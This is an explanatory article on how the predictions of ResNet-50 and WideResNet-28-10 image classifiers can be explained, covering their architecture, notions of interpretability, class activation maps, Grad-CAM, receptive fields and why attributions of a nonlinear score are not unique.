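# Explaining the predictions of deep image classifiers such as ResNet-50 and WideResNet-28-10

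## The two networks and why they are called black boxes

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns a label for it, such as "rooster" or "volcano". Most modern ones are deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights by adjusting them slightly over many passes through a large collection of labelled pictures, until the network labels most pictures correctly. The network can be very accurate, but usually nobody, including its makers, can say why it gave a particular picture a particular label. This is why people call such networks black boxes. The research field that tries to explain their predictions is called explainable AI or interpretability.

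ResNet-50 and WideResNet-28-10 are well-known deep image classifiers. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) presented ResNet-50, and *Wide Residual Networks* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016) presented WideResNet-28-10, which has fewer but much wider layers.

### From pixels to a score

A colour photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). ResNet-50's usual input is 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers.

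The basic operation is convolution. A small window slides over the grid, and at each position the network multiplies the numbers inside the window by a fixed set of weights and adds up the products. The weights are the same at every position, so the sum is large wherever a particular local pattern occurs. The sums form a grid called a feature map, or channel. A layer has many sets of weights, and each set produces its own feature map. ResNet-50's first layer has 64 sets, each with 147 weights for a window of 7 by 7 pixels in three colours. Later convolutions take all the previous layer's feature maps as input, so they detect combinations of earlier patterns.

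Two smaller operations, batch normalization and the rectified linear unit (ReLU), accompany each convolution. Batch normalization rescales every channel. During training, the scale depends on the images processed together. After training it is fixed, and He et al. note that the operation then amounts to a constant scale and a constant offset. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so ReLU(t) = max(0, t).

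Stacking more of these layers can make a plain network less accurate, even though an extra layer could simply pass its input along. A plain 34-layer network that He and colleagues trained made more errors than an 18-layer one (28.54% against 27.94%), and it was worse even on its own training pictures. They addressed this with the residual block, in which a few layers compute some function F of the block's input x, and the block then adds x back, so that its output is x + F(x). The path that carries x around the layers is the skip connection. If changing x wouldn't help, the layers' weights can shrink towards zero and x passes through unchanged. With skip connections, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.03%.

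After the last block, global average pooling replaces each feature map with the average of its values. A final linear layer then computes one raw score per class, the logit:

logit of class c = b_c + Σ_k w_ck · (average of feature map k)

Here w_ck is the weight that connects feature map k to class c, and b_c is a constant. The final step, softmax, turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 67%, 24% and 9%. If the second logit drops from 1 to 0, the first class rises to 79%, although its own logit is unchanged. This is a good reason to explain the logit rather than the probability, as most methods do.

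### The two networks layer by layer

ResNet-50 was trained on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. WideResNet-28-10 was trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, which each have 50,000 tiny training images, in 10 and 100 classes respectively.

| | ResNet-50 | WideResNet-28-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 224 × 224 pixels | 32 × 32 pixels |
| First convolution | 64 channels | 16 channels |
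| Residual blocks | 3 + 4 + 6 + 3 = 16 | 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 |
| Grid in each group of blocks | 56, 28, 14, 7 | 32, 16, 8 |
| Channels leaving each group | 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048 | 160, 320, 640 |
| Classes | 1,000 | 10 or 100 |
| Weights | 25.6 million | 36.5 million |

In ResNet-50, the first convolution moves its window two pixels at a time, which halves the grid to 112 by 112. A max-pooling step, which keeps only the largest value in each small window, halves it again. The next 16 blocks are "bottleneck" blocks with three convolutions each. A 1 × 1 convolution reduces the number of channels (from 256 to 64 in most of the first group), a 3 × 3 convolution processes the result, and another 1 × 1 convolution restores the number of channels. The 50 in the name counts the 48 convolutions in these blocks, the first convolution and the final linear layer. In twelve of the blocks, the skip connection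 copies x exactly. In the first block of each group, the number of channels grows, so an extra 1 × 1 convolution on the skip path makes the two shapes match.

The last block outputs a 7 by 7 grid of positions with 2,048 channels. Each position sits over a patch of 32 by 32 pixels but can depend on practically the whole photograph, because the windows of all the earlier layers add up.

WideResNet-28-10 uses "basic" blocks of two 3 × 3 convolutions, with no reduction in channels between them. Zagoruyko and Komodakis write WRN-n-k for a network with n convolutional layers and a widening factor of k. With k = 10, the three groups of blocks have ten times the 16, 32 and 64 channels of the thin original. The 28 convolutional layers are the 24 in the twelve blocks, the first layer, and three 1 × 1 convolutions on the skip paths, one at the start of each group. Judging by these layer sizes, about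 three quarters of the 36.5 million weights are in the last group, where the grid is 8 by 8. The similarly named WideResNet-50, which appears in many comparisons, is instead a ResNet-50 whose inner 3 × 3 convolutions are twice as wide.

The two networks also order their operations differently. ResNet-50 applies convolution, then normalization, then ReLU, with the last ReLU of each block coming after the addition. WideResNet-28-10 applies normalization and ReLU before each convolution, and nothing after the addition. After the first block of a group, the values on WideResNet-28-10's skip path therefore undergo only additions until the group ends. In both networks, methods that pass credit for a prediction backwards must divide it between two paths at each addition.

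ResNet-50's top guess was wrong on 22.85% of ImageNet's validation images when He and colleagues averaged over ten crops of each image, and on 20.74% when they averaged over several image sizes. Zagoruyko and Komodakis report an error of 24.01% with one crop. WideResNet-28-10 had an error of 4.00% on CIFAR-10 and 19.25% on CIFAR-100, or 3.89% and 18.85% with dropout, which switches off random values during training. It beat a thin residual network of 1,001 layers on both datasets.

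In 2026, neither ResNet-50 nor WideResNet-28-10 is close to the state of the art in image recognition. By 2023, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel were already treating ConvNeXt and the vision transformer as the latest generation in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). The best of the nine models they compared labelled about 85% of ImageNet's validation pictures correctly. The two older networks remain useful as test objects because anyone can download them and run them on modest hardware, and because a decade of results on residual networks is available for comparison.

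### Hidden, or merely incomprehensible

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses "black box" to mean either a function too complicated for any human to comprehend or a function that is proprietary. Rudin's main example of a proprietary function is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. Outsiders can only supply inputs and look at outputs. A secret function can still be simple. Rudin reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS does, and a company could keep rules like these secret too.

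All the weights of ResNet-50 and WideResNet-28-10 are public. A researcher can inspect any feature map for any picture, set a channel to zero and run the network again, or compute exactly how the logit responds to a tiny change in any pixel. But the computation as a whole is too complicated for anyone to follow, and only in that sense are these networks inherently black boxes.

The term "black box", in its query-only sense, also applies to explanation methods. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2021) divides these into black-box methods, which use only a network's inputs and outputs, and white-box methods, which also use its architecture and weights. Sliding a grey square over a photograph and recording how the score changes is a black-box method. Someone who applies it to ResNet-50 could use the architecture and weights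 but chooses not to. The benefit is that the same code will work on a classifier available only through a company's interface. The drawback, according to Ayyar and colleagues, is that such a method can reveal that the network depends on an odd region of the picture but cannot trace this to particular layers or filters.

Calling a network "too complicated to comprehend" is vague without a definition of comprehension. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separates three kinds of transparency, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by the same three names. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. ResNet-50 needs 3.8 billion multiply-and-add steps per picture, which would take a person 120 years at one step a second, day and night. A model is decomposable if every input, weight and intermediate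 value has its own intuitive meaning, and most of those in ResNet-50 do not.

The third kind, algorithmic transparency, has shifted in meaning. Lipton used it to mean that one can prove training will converge to a unique solution, and there is no such proof for deep networks. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* defines it as a mathematical process from input to output that is fully open to scrutiny. ResNet-50 arguably meets this definition, but such openness is of little use in a network that large.

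### Is complex structure to blame?

Researchers usually attribute the opacity of these models to their structure. Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, cite their "nested non-linear structure". That seems right but incomplete, because the phrase covers nonlinearity and depth but omits distributed features and size. Each of the four hinders a different kind of understanding.

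Nonlinearity is the main reason it is hard to tell how much each pixel contributed to a prediction. Without its ReLUs and its one max-pooling step, ResNet-50 would consist only of convolution, fixed rescaling, addition and averaging. Apart from added constants, these steps are all linear, and a chain of linear steps is equivalent to a single linear step. The fifty layers would therefore be equivalent to one table, with a weight for each of the 150,528 inputs and each of the 1,000 classes. Each input's contribution to a logit would be its value times its weight, with the same weight in every photograph, so depth alone would not make the contributions hard to work out.

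The ReLUs break this arrangement. The function max(0, a − b) with a = 1 is a simple example. If b is 0, the output is 1 and rises and falls with a. If b is 3, the output is 0 and a small change in a does nothing, so how much a matters depends on b. In ResNet-50, the input photograph determines which ReLUs are active. The network behaves like a linear function as long as that pattern stays the same, but a different photograph produces a different pattern and therefore different weights. Lipton makes the same point about saliency maps, which show how sensitive the score is to each pixel. Moving one pixel may change the map greatly, whereas a linear model's weights are the same for every input.

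Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) made this comparison formal in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*. They asked how hard it is, in the worst case, for any algorithm to answer certain questions about a classifier whose inputs and output are all yes or no. One question is how few inputs would have to change to flip the output. Another is which smallest set of inputs guarantees the output whatever the rest may be. For a linear classifier, both can be answered in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. For ReLU networks, the first is NP-complete, and the second is complete for a class that theorists believe to be harder. A ReLU can act as a logical NOT, max(0, 1 − x), or as an AND, max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), so a network can contain any logical formula, and questions about the network are then as hard as questions about the formula.

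These hardness results already hold for networks with only a few layers. Barceló and colleagues needed a finer theory to detect any effect of depth. With it, they showed that the flip-the-answer question is easier for networks of 6 layers than for networks of 36, if the weights have limited precision and an unproven assumption about complexity classes is true. Depth therefore matters here, but much less than the step from linear to nonlinear. These results should be read cautiously, because the theorems concern the worst possible network and not a trained image classifier. By the same measure, the smallest-guarantee question is NP-complete even for decision trees, which people usually consider easy to read. Barceló and colleagues do not present their measure as the definition of interpretability.

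In a real network, depth puts many layers of computation between the pixels and the values that decide the answer. The first layer is readable because its filters apply directly to colours, so one can print them as small pictures. Zimmermann and colleagues left first-layer convolutions out of their study of single channels for this reason. Forty layers later, a channel responds to combinations of combinations of earlier features, and its weights no longer form a recognisable picture.

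ResNet-50's final layer is hard to interpret for a different reason. It is a linear model with 2,048 inputs, so we can calculate exactly how much each input added to the logit for "rooster". But these contributions do not help explain the prediction, because the inputs have no names. The layer therefore fails Lipton's condition for decomposability, which requires the inputs themselves to be interpretable.

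Some channels can be named by checking what they respond to, but others are polysemantic, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) defines as responding to several unrelated properties. Polysemanticity may increase towards the output. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) scored every channel in two layers of an image network for polysemanticity, and the median channel in the later layer scored higher than three quarters of the channels in the earlier one.

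Mixed channels may result from superposition, a popular explanation in which the network stores more features than it has channels, so features have to share them. But mixed channels don't prove superposition, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* gives a counterexample. If a network keeps its features perfectly separate, but along directions that run diagonally to the channels, every channel will look mixed even if there are no more features than channels. In both cases, individual channels are often the wrong units to label.

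The size of these networks prevents a person from simulating them, but it rules out very little else. Lipton argues that linear models with enough inputs, unwieldy rule lists and deep decision trees can all be less transparent than a compact neural network. The collapsed linear version of ResNet-50 supports this. Its full table would have some 150 million entries, about six times as many numbers as the real network. Nobody could hold that table in mind, but it would still explain any single prediction perfectly well.

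Larger networks do not seem to have units that are harder to interpret. Zimmermann and colleagues showed people nine pictures that strongly activate one unit of a network and nine that activate it least, then asked which of two new pictures would activate it more. They gathered over 130,000 answers on 767 units from nine models, including ResNet-50 and WideResNet-50. With natural photographs as the examples, people were right roughly 80% of the time for every model, where guessing would give 50%. The models ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million weights, and size made no practical difference, even though larger models have more channels to spare for one feature each. The 80% is a favorable figure because it comes from the most extreme pictures available, and scores dropped sharply on harder ones.

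### One prediction or the whole model

A person who asks for an explanation of ResNet-50 may want to know why it labelled a particular photograph a rooster, how it recognises roosters in general, or how the whole network works. In *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) mainly distinguish local interpretability, which covers the reasons for one specific decision, from global interpretability, which covers the model's whole logic and every possible outcome. They define explaining a black box globally as finding a comprehensible model that imitates it on all inputs.

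It is easy to mistake a finding about one prediction for a finding about the model. Samek, Wiegand and Müller print a heat map, a picture in which colours mark how much each pixel counted, for a photograph that a network had correctly labelled "rooster". The red comb and the wattle stand out. One heat map cannot show whether the network needs a comb to recognise a rooster, or would give the same label if a red glove replaced the comb.

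Most methods for explaining networks like these two are post-hoc. They take a trained network, leave it unchanged and compute an account of what it did. Lipton sees their appeal in letting people interpret an opaque model without losing accuracy. The alternative is to constrain the network's design from the start so that people can follow its calculation, and Rudin thinks high-stakes decisions require this.

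Rudin objects to post-hoc explanation on logical grounds. Rudin defines an explanation as a second model that imitates the first. If it imitated the first perfectly, the original would be unnecessary, so any explanation worth having must be wrong somewhere. This is a strong argument against a decision tree that stands in for all of ResNet-50, but a weaker one against an explanation of a single prediction. A report of how much each of the 2,048 channel averages added to one logit can be exact, because it doesn't replace or approximate the network. However, it omits most of how the network reached its prediction, and Rudin also criticizes explanations for being incomplete. Rudin reproduces two heat maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. The maps show where in the photograph the evidence came from,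 but not how the network used it.

Explaining a single prediction can be harder than explaining the whole model, depending on the model and the question. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) shows this for sufficient sets, which are sets of input features that fix the answer however the other features vary. In a linear model, the smallest sufficient set is easy to find for one input but hard to find for all inputs at once. In a neural network, finding it for one input is the harder problem. Bassan and colleagues attribute this partly to the fact that one prediction can have exponentially many minimal sufficient sets, while the whole model has only one, which includes every feature that ever makes a difference. For a photograph classifier, that set would probably contain nearly every pixel, so it would be of little use as an explanation.

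## What it means to divide a prediction among parts of an image

A sufficient set only separates the pixels that fix the answer from those that do not. Most explanation methods for image classifiers instead give each part of the image a number, its attribution, which measures how much of the score came from that part.

The attributions form an additive decomposition if they add up to the score. For an image x with d parts and a logit f(x), this means

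R_1 + R_2 + … + R_d = f(x)

A positive attribution R_i means that part i of the image is evidence for the class, and a negative R_i means that it is evidence against it. Completeness is the property that the attributions add up to the score f(x). Many methods explain the score relative to a baseline x′, an input that stands for "nothing present", so their attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′) instead. The parts may be single pixels, larger patches, or positions in one of the network's feature maps.

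### The linear case

The score of a linear classifier is

f(x) = b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + … + w_dx_d

The obvious attribution is R_i = w_i x_i, which leaves the constant b unassigned to any pixel. Suppose an image has three pixels with values 3, 1 and 0, the weights are 2, −1 and 5, and b is 0. The score is 6 − 1 + 0 = 5. The third pixel has the largest weight but contributes nothing, because its value is zero.

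Whether that pixel is important depends on the question. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes sensitivity analysis from decomposition. Sensitivity analysis measures how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly. Decomposition accounts for the score the image already has. For a linear classifier, sensitivity analysis returns |w_i| or w_i², whatever the pixel values are. In the example, the values of |w_i| are 2, 1 and 5, so the third pixel ranks first. Their sum, 8, is unrelated to the score of 5.

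Samek and colleagues show the difference on a photograph of the class "scooter". The sensitivity map marks large areas of empty street, because painting something like a motorbike there would raise the score. Their decomposition marks only structures that look like parts of a scooter. Both maps can be right, since sensitivities show how to change the label, while the decomposition shows what the label was based on.

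The product w_i x_i makes sense as a contribution only if x_i = 0 means that something is absent, which is doubtful for pixels. "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" subtracts the average training image from every photograph before it enters the network, so an input of zero means the average colour at that position, not black. With zero as the baseline, a pixel of exactly that colour gets no credit, however much the classifier relies on it. With a different baseline x′, the attribution becomes w_i(x_i − x′_i).

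Completeness alone doesn't single out w_i x_i, even for a linear classifier. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) gives two rules for dividing the score into shares that add up to it. Suppose two inputs contribute terms of 3 and −2 and the constant is 1, so the score is 2. One rule divides the score in proportion to the absolute size of the terms, which gives 1.2 and 0.8. The other keeps each term and splits the constant equally, which gives 3.5 and −1.5. Under the proportional rule, every input appears to support whatever the classifier decided, which Bach and colleagues consider unrealistic for many problems.

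A better reason to prefer w_i x_i is that setting x_i to zero lowers a linear classifier's score by exactly w_i x_i, whatever the other inputs are. An input's share therefore equals the effect of removing it. This no longer holds in nonlinear networks.

### The class activation map

Average pooling and the final layer are both linear in the feature maps, so ResNet-50 and WideResNet-28-10 each allow one exact decomposition, among the cells of the final grid. Write A_k(cell) for the value of feature map k in one cell as it enters the pooling step, and N for the number of cells. The logit of class c is the constant b_c plus each feature map's average times its weight w_ck. Collecting the terms cell by cell gives

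b_c + Σ_cells [ (1/N) Σ_k w_ck A_k(cell) ]

The expression in square brackets is the share of one cell. ResNet-50 has 7 × 7 = 49 cells, and WideResNet-28-10 has 8 × 8 = 64. The grid of shares is the class activation map, or CAM, introduced in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015). The paper omits the factor 1/N, which only rescales the map, and sets b_c to zero because it hardly affected accuracy.

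In a small example, the grid has 2 by 2 cells and two channels, and the class has weights of 3 and −1 for those channels and a constant of 0.5.

| Cell | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | 3 × channel 1 − channel 2 | Share (divided by 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 12 | 3 |
| Top right | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 6 | −6 | −1.5 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 0 | 6 | 1.5 |

The network averages each channel first. Both averages are 2, so the logit is 0.5 + 3 × 2 − 1 × 2 = 4.5. The four shares add up to 4, and adding the constant 0.5 gives 4.5 again. The logit can also be divided by channel, into 6 and −2, or by both channel and cell. For ResNet-50, this last and finest division has 49 × 2,048 = 100,352 terms. All these divisions are exact, but only the division by cell can be drawn over a photograph.

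Zhou and colleagues had to modify older networks to get such maps. They replaced the last layers of AlexNet, VGGnet and GoogLeNet with average pooling and a linear layer, then trained the networks further. This usually lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points. ResNet-50 and WideResNet-28-10 don't need this change because they already end with these layers.

Each class has its own weights, and so its own map. For one photograph of a domed building, Zhou and colleagues found that the map for "dome" was bright on the round upper part and the map for "palace" on the flat lower part. A single map can mislead someone who wants to know why the network chose one class over another. A cell that adds 2 to the logit for "rooster" and 2 to the logit for "hen" looks bright in both maps but favours neither class. Subtracting the "hen" map from the "rooster" map sets such cells to zero. The values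 in the resulting map add up to the difference between the two logits, apart from the constants. This difference alone determines the ratio of the two probabilities after softmax.

### Grad-CAM gives the same map in these networks

Many networks do not end in pooling and a single linear layer. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, extended the idea to them by using gradients. The gradient of the logit with respect to a value is the rate at which the logit changes when that value changes slightly. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all cells of a feature map to get one weight per channel, adds up the weighted feature maps, and applies a ReLU:

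α_k = (1/N) Σ_cells ∂(logit)/∂A_k(cell)

map(cell) = ReLU( Σ_k α_k A_k(cell) )

In ResNet-50 and WideResNet-28-10, raising one value of feature map k by 1 raises the map's average by 1/N and the logit by w_ck/N. The gradient is the same in every cell, so its average α_k is also w_ck/N, as the derivation in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) confirms. Before the ReLU, Grad-CAM's value for each cell is therefore exactly that cell's share of the logit. Selvaraju and colleagues write in their main text that α_k equals w_ck. They mention the factor 1/N in an appendix, where they note that rescaling the map for display removes it. The rescaled map is fine as a picture, but its values no longer add up to the logit.

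The final ReLU also breaks completeness. In the worked example, it turns the −1.5 of the bottom left cell into 0, so the map adds up to 5.5 instead of 4. Selvaraju and colleagues included the ReLU because they wanted only the evidence for a class. It helps the map find objects. Without it, their method failed to name and locate the object in 74.98% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 59.65% with it. But finding an object is a different task from accounting for a score, and someone asking why the logit was not higher needs to see the −1.5.

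*Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) proposes multiplying gradient and activation cell by cell, without averaging the gradient first. In a network that ends in pooling and one linear layer, this too gives the class activation map. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM differ in earlier layers, where the gradient varies between cells. If a channel's gradient is 2 in one cell and −2 in another, it averages to zero and Grad-CAM ignores the channel, while HiResCAM keeps both cells. At the final grid of ResNet-50, CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM differ only in scaling and in whether they discard negative values, so comparing them there effectively tests a single method.

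Some other methods related to CAM give different maps because they use different channel weights. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes several. Score-CAM uses each feature map as a mask over the photograph and takes the resulting score as the channel's weight, which requires 2,048 runs of ResNet-50 per explanation. Eigen-CAM derives its weights from the main patterns of variation in the feature maps and ignores the class. Such weights may produce attractive maps, but in these two networks they generally lose the exact sum that CAM gives without extra computation.

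### A cell is not a region of the photograph

Zhou and colleagues enlarge the class activation map to the size of the photograph and lay it on top. Each cell then covers one patch, but its value depends on a much larger area of the photograph, called its receptive field, so the cell's share is not exactly the contribution of that patch.

Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive a formula for the width of this area:

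width = 1 + Σ_layers (window width − 1) × spacing

The spacing is the number of pixels between neighbouring positions in the grid that the layer takes as input. It starts at 1 and doubles each time a layer halves the grid. A window of width 3 extends one grid position further on either side, so it adds twice the spacing. 1 × 1 convolutions, ReLUs, normalization and additions use only one position, so they add nothing. Where a skip connection rejoins its block, the longer path determines the width.

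For WideResNet-28-10, the calculation uses the layer table of Zagoruyko and Komodakis:

| 3 × 3 convolutions | Spacing | Pixels added |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 1 | 2 |
| Group 1, all eight | 1 | 16 |
| Group 2, first one | 1 | 2 |
| Group 2, other seven | 2 | 28 |
| Group 3, first one | 2 | 4 |
| Group 3, other seven | 4 | 56 |

These add up to 108, so the receptive field is 109 pixels wide, more than three times the width of the 32-pixel image.

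ResNet-50 exists in two versions. In the original, the first 1 × 1 convolution of a group halves the grid, so all the group's 3 × 3 convolutions take the coarser grid as input. In the now-common variant, the first 3 × 3 convolution halves the grid instead, so it is still applied to the finer grid.

| Layers | Original | Common variant |
|---|---|---|
| First 7 × 7 convolution | 6 | 6 |
| 3 × 3 max-pooling | 4 | 4 |
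| Group 1, three 3 × 3 convolutions | 24 | 24 |
| Group 2, four 3 × 3 convolutions | 64 | 56 |
| Group 3, six 3 × 3 convolutions | 192 | 176 |
| Group 4, three 3 × 3 convolutions | 192 | 160 |
| Width, including the 1 in the formula | 483 | 427 |

The photograph is only 224 pixels wide, and in WideResNet-28-10 and the original ResNet-50, every cell can depend on every pixel. In the common variant, only the cells along the top and left edges miss any pixels, and they miss just a strip of 10 pixels on the opposite side. Enlarging the heat map evenly introduces another small error. According to the formula that Araujo and colleagues give, the receptive fields in the common variant are centred at pixels 0, 32, 64 and so on up to 192, but the enlarged map places the cells around pixels 16, 48, 80 and so on, which shifts the map half a cell towards the lower right.

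Knowing that a distant pixel can influence a cell tells us little about how much it does. Araujo and colleagues point out that pixels near the centre of a receptive field have more paths through the network to the cell. Luo, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that influence falls off from the centre like a bell curve and that the area with real influence fills only a fraction of the theoretical receptive field.

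Tests on locating objects also suggest that each cell still corresponds roughly to its own place in the image. Zhou and colleagues drew a box around the largest bright area of each map. Their best network had learned only from image labels, not boxes, yet it named and located the object within five guesses on 57% of ImageNet's validation pictures. That would be hard to explain if the cells mixed information from everywhere. The same experiment gives reason for caution about coarse grids such as ResNet-50's, which is 7 by 7. The best network had a 14 by 14 grid, and the original GoogLeNet, with a 7 by 7 grid, located objects less well although it classified them better.

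So the map is a reasonable guide to location on average, but not necessarily in a particular photograph. Part of the share assigned to a cell over the grass may come from a rooster's comb a hundred pixels away. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet* (Otsuki, Iida and colleagues, 2024) makes a related criticism of Grad-CAM, that it relies on the output of the last convolutional layer and may hide what earlier layers contributed. An exact account in terms of pixels would have to divide every value in the final grid among the 150,528 inputs, going back through all the network's ReLUs.

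### Why a nonlinear score has no unique division

Suppose a score depends on two cues, a and b, which might stand for a rooster's comb and wattle, and either cue is enough for the full score. A single ReLU can produce this behaviour:

f(a, b) = 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b)

In the two-cue example, let a = 1 and b = 2, with a baseline of (0, 0). The score is 1 with both cues and 0 with neither. Removing either cue alone leaves the score at 1, because the other cue is enough to produce it. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses the same small network, with both cues at 1, to show that methods based on hiding parts of the input can miss important features. Sensitivity analysis also fails, because the score is flat once a + b exceeds 1, so both gradients are zero.

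In the opposite case, the score is positive only when both cues are present. Here g(a, b) = max(0, a + b − 1), evaluated at a = 1, b = 1, and the ReLU acts as a logical AND.

| | Either cue suffices: f at (1, 2) | Both cues needed: g at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Score with both cues | 1 | 1 |
| Score with only a | 1 | 0 |
| Score with only b | 1 | 0 |
| Score with neither | 0 | 0 |
| Losses from removing each cue alone | 0 + 0 = 0 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
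| Gains from adding each cue alone | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

Both scores are 1, but removing one cue at a time gives shares that sum to 0 in one case and to 2 in the other. Adding one cue at a time reverses the error. The cause is the interaction between the cues, the part of the score that belongs to neither cue alone:

interaction = f(a, b) − f(a, 0) − f(0, b) + f(0, 0)

The interaction is −1 when either cue suffices and +1 when both are needed. It is always zero for a linear classifier, so removing an input gives it the same share as adding it. With two cues, the losses from removal sum to the change in score plus the interaction, and the gains from addition sum to the change minus the interaction.

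A complete decomposition has to assign the interaction between cues to individual cues. One way is to add the cues in sequence and credit each with the change it causes. The credits always add up to the total change, but how they are split depends on the order. In the two-cue example, the first cue added gets 1 and the other gets 0. When both cues are needed, the last one added gets all the credit.

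For g at (1, 1), the cues play identical roles, so half each seems fair. The two-cue example is less clear because b is twice as large as a. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a straight line from the baseline, assigns one third to a and two thirds to b. One can argue for this split because it matches the cues' shares of the sum a + b. Shapley values, which average over all orders of adding the cues, assign half to each. One can argue for this too, since either cue alone would have produced the full score and the extra strength of b made no difference. Both methods are complete, and nothing else about f could decide between them.

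A complete set of scores can also hide the fact that an output depends on several inputs together. Shrikumar and colleagues discuss the smaller of two inputs, min(a, b), which a ReLU network can compute as a − max(0, a − b). For a = 3 and b = 2 with a baseline of zero, one rule in their method, DeepLIFT, assigns the whole score of 2 to b and none to a. The sum is correct, but a reader would not guess that the output depends on both inputs. Shrikumar and colleagues regard this as misleading and designed a second rule to avoid it.

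In ResNet-50, completeness is one equation with 150,528 unknowns, so satisfying it does not show that the individual numbers are right. It is still a useful check because it catches methods that lose part of the score or count it twice, such as removing one cue at a time.

### Five choices behind an attribution

If the function doesn't determine how to divide a prediction, the division depends on the method. In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey reviewed methods that divide a single prediction among input features and traced their differences to five choices. Each choice can change the division, even in the two-cue example.

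| Choice | Question | Effect in the two-cue example |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What does it mean for a feature to be absent? | If an absent cue is zero, the score without either cue is 0. If an absent cue is merely unknown, and half of all images have both cues and half have neither, the expected score is ½, which leaves only ½ to divide. |
| Reference | What do we compare the image with? | Compared with (0, 0), there is 1 to divide. Compared with (1, 0), there is nothing to divide, because a alone already gives the full score. |
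| Path | Which route leads from the reference to the image? | Adding a first gives a everything, and adding b first gives b everything. |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered images count as nearby? | If none of them lacks both cues, the score never moves and both cues get 0. If all four combinations are equally common, a linear fit gives each cue ½. |
| Conservation rule | Which quantity does the method pass back through the layers? | At (1, 2) the ReLU outputs 0, so dividing the output itself credits only the constant 1. Dividing the change from the baseline credits only the cues. |

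A single method rarely involves all five choices. Hiding a patch of the photograph requires deciding what to put in its place but no path, and passing credit back through the layers requires no altered images. Sarpong and Commey argue that every method requires at least one of these choices, and that researchers should report the ones they made along with the heat map. This matters in practice because, according to their survey, one comparison of six methods on four tasks found that the methods' importance rankings for the same prediction had a median correlation below 0.5.

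They conclude that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the network only to the extent that the methods make the same choices. This is slightly too strong. For a linear classifier with a fixed baseline, every path gives the same attributions. If two paths from the same baseline give different attributions, the difference comes from the paths, but it also proves that the network's score contains interactions between features.

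The class activation map largely avoids these problems because the calculation after the final grid is linear, so the choice of path or order doesn't change the result. It still uses a reference, feature maps that are zero everywhere, which perhaps no real photograph produces. Sarpong and Commey also note that the class activation map, like related methods, does not completely decompose the prediction at the level of pixels.

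### Dividing the score and dividing the image

The five choices apply once the features are fixed, but someone first has to decide what the parts of an image are. The parts can be regions, but they can also be whole images that add up to the original. For example, adding a blurred copy of a photograph, pixel by pixel, to the fine detail that the blur removed restores the photograph exactly. In general, one can write an image as a sum of component images, x = x⁽¹⁾ + x⁽²⁾ + …, in infinitely many ways.

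Such a sum divides the image but does not necessarily divide the score. For a linear classifier without a constant, the scores of the components add up to the score of the whole. With a ReLU, they generally do not. The input (1, 2) of the two-cue example is the sum of (1, 0) and (0, 2). Each component scores 1, so the component scores add up to 2, but the whole input scores 1. For g, the components (1, 0) and (0, 1) both score 0, but their sum (1, 1) scores 1. Likewise, running ResNet-50 on a blurred photograph and then on the leftover detail would give two logits with no fixed relation to the logit for the original photograph.

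One can connect the two kinds of division by attaching a dial to each component. Let

F(z_1, z_2) = f(z_1x⁽¹⁾ + z_2x⁽²⁾)

F is the score of the photograph when both dials are at 1, and the score of an all-zero input when both are at 0. Any attribution method can divide the difference between these scores among the dials instead of the pixels. An ordinary pixel heat map is the special case in which each component contains a single pixel and is zero elsewhere. Components such as coarse shapes and fine textures can show whether a score depended on an animal's outline or its fur, which a map of locations cannot do when both occupy the same pixels. We still have to make all five choices, because the dials can interact just as the cues do.

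## Gradients and paths from a baseline

A class activation map assigns credit to the 49 or 64 cells of the final grid. Assigning credit to pixels requires measuring how each pixel affects the logit through all the layers, and the simplest measure is the gradient.

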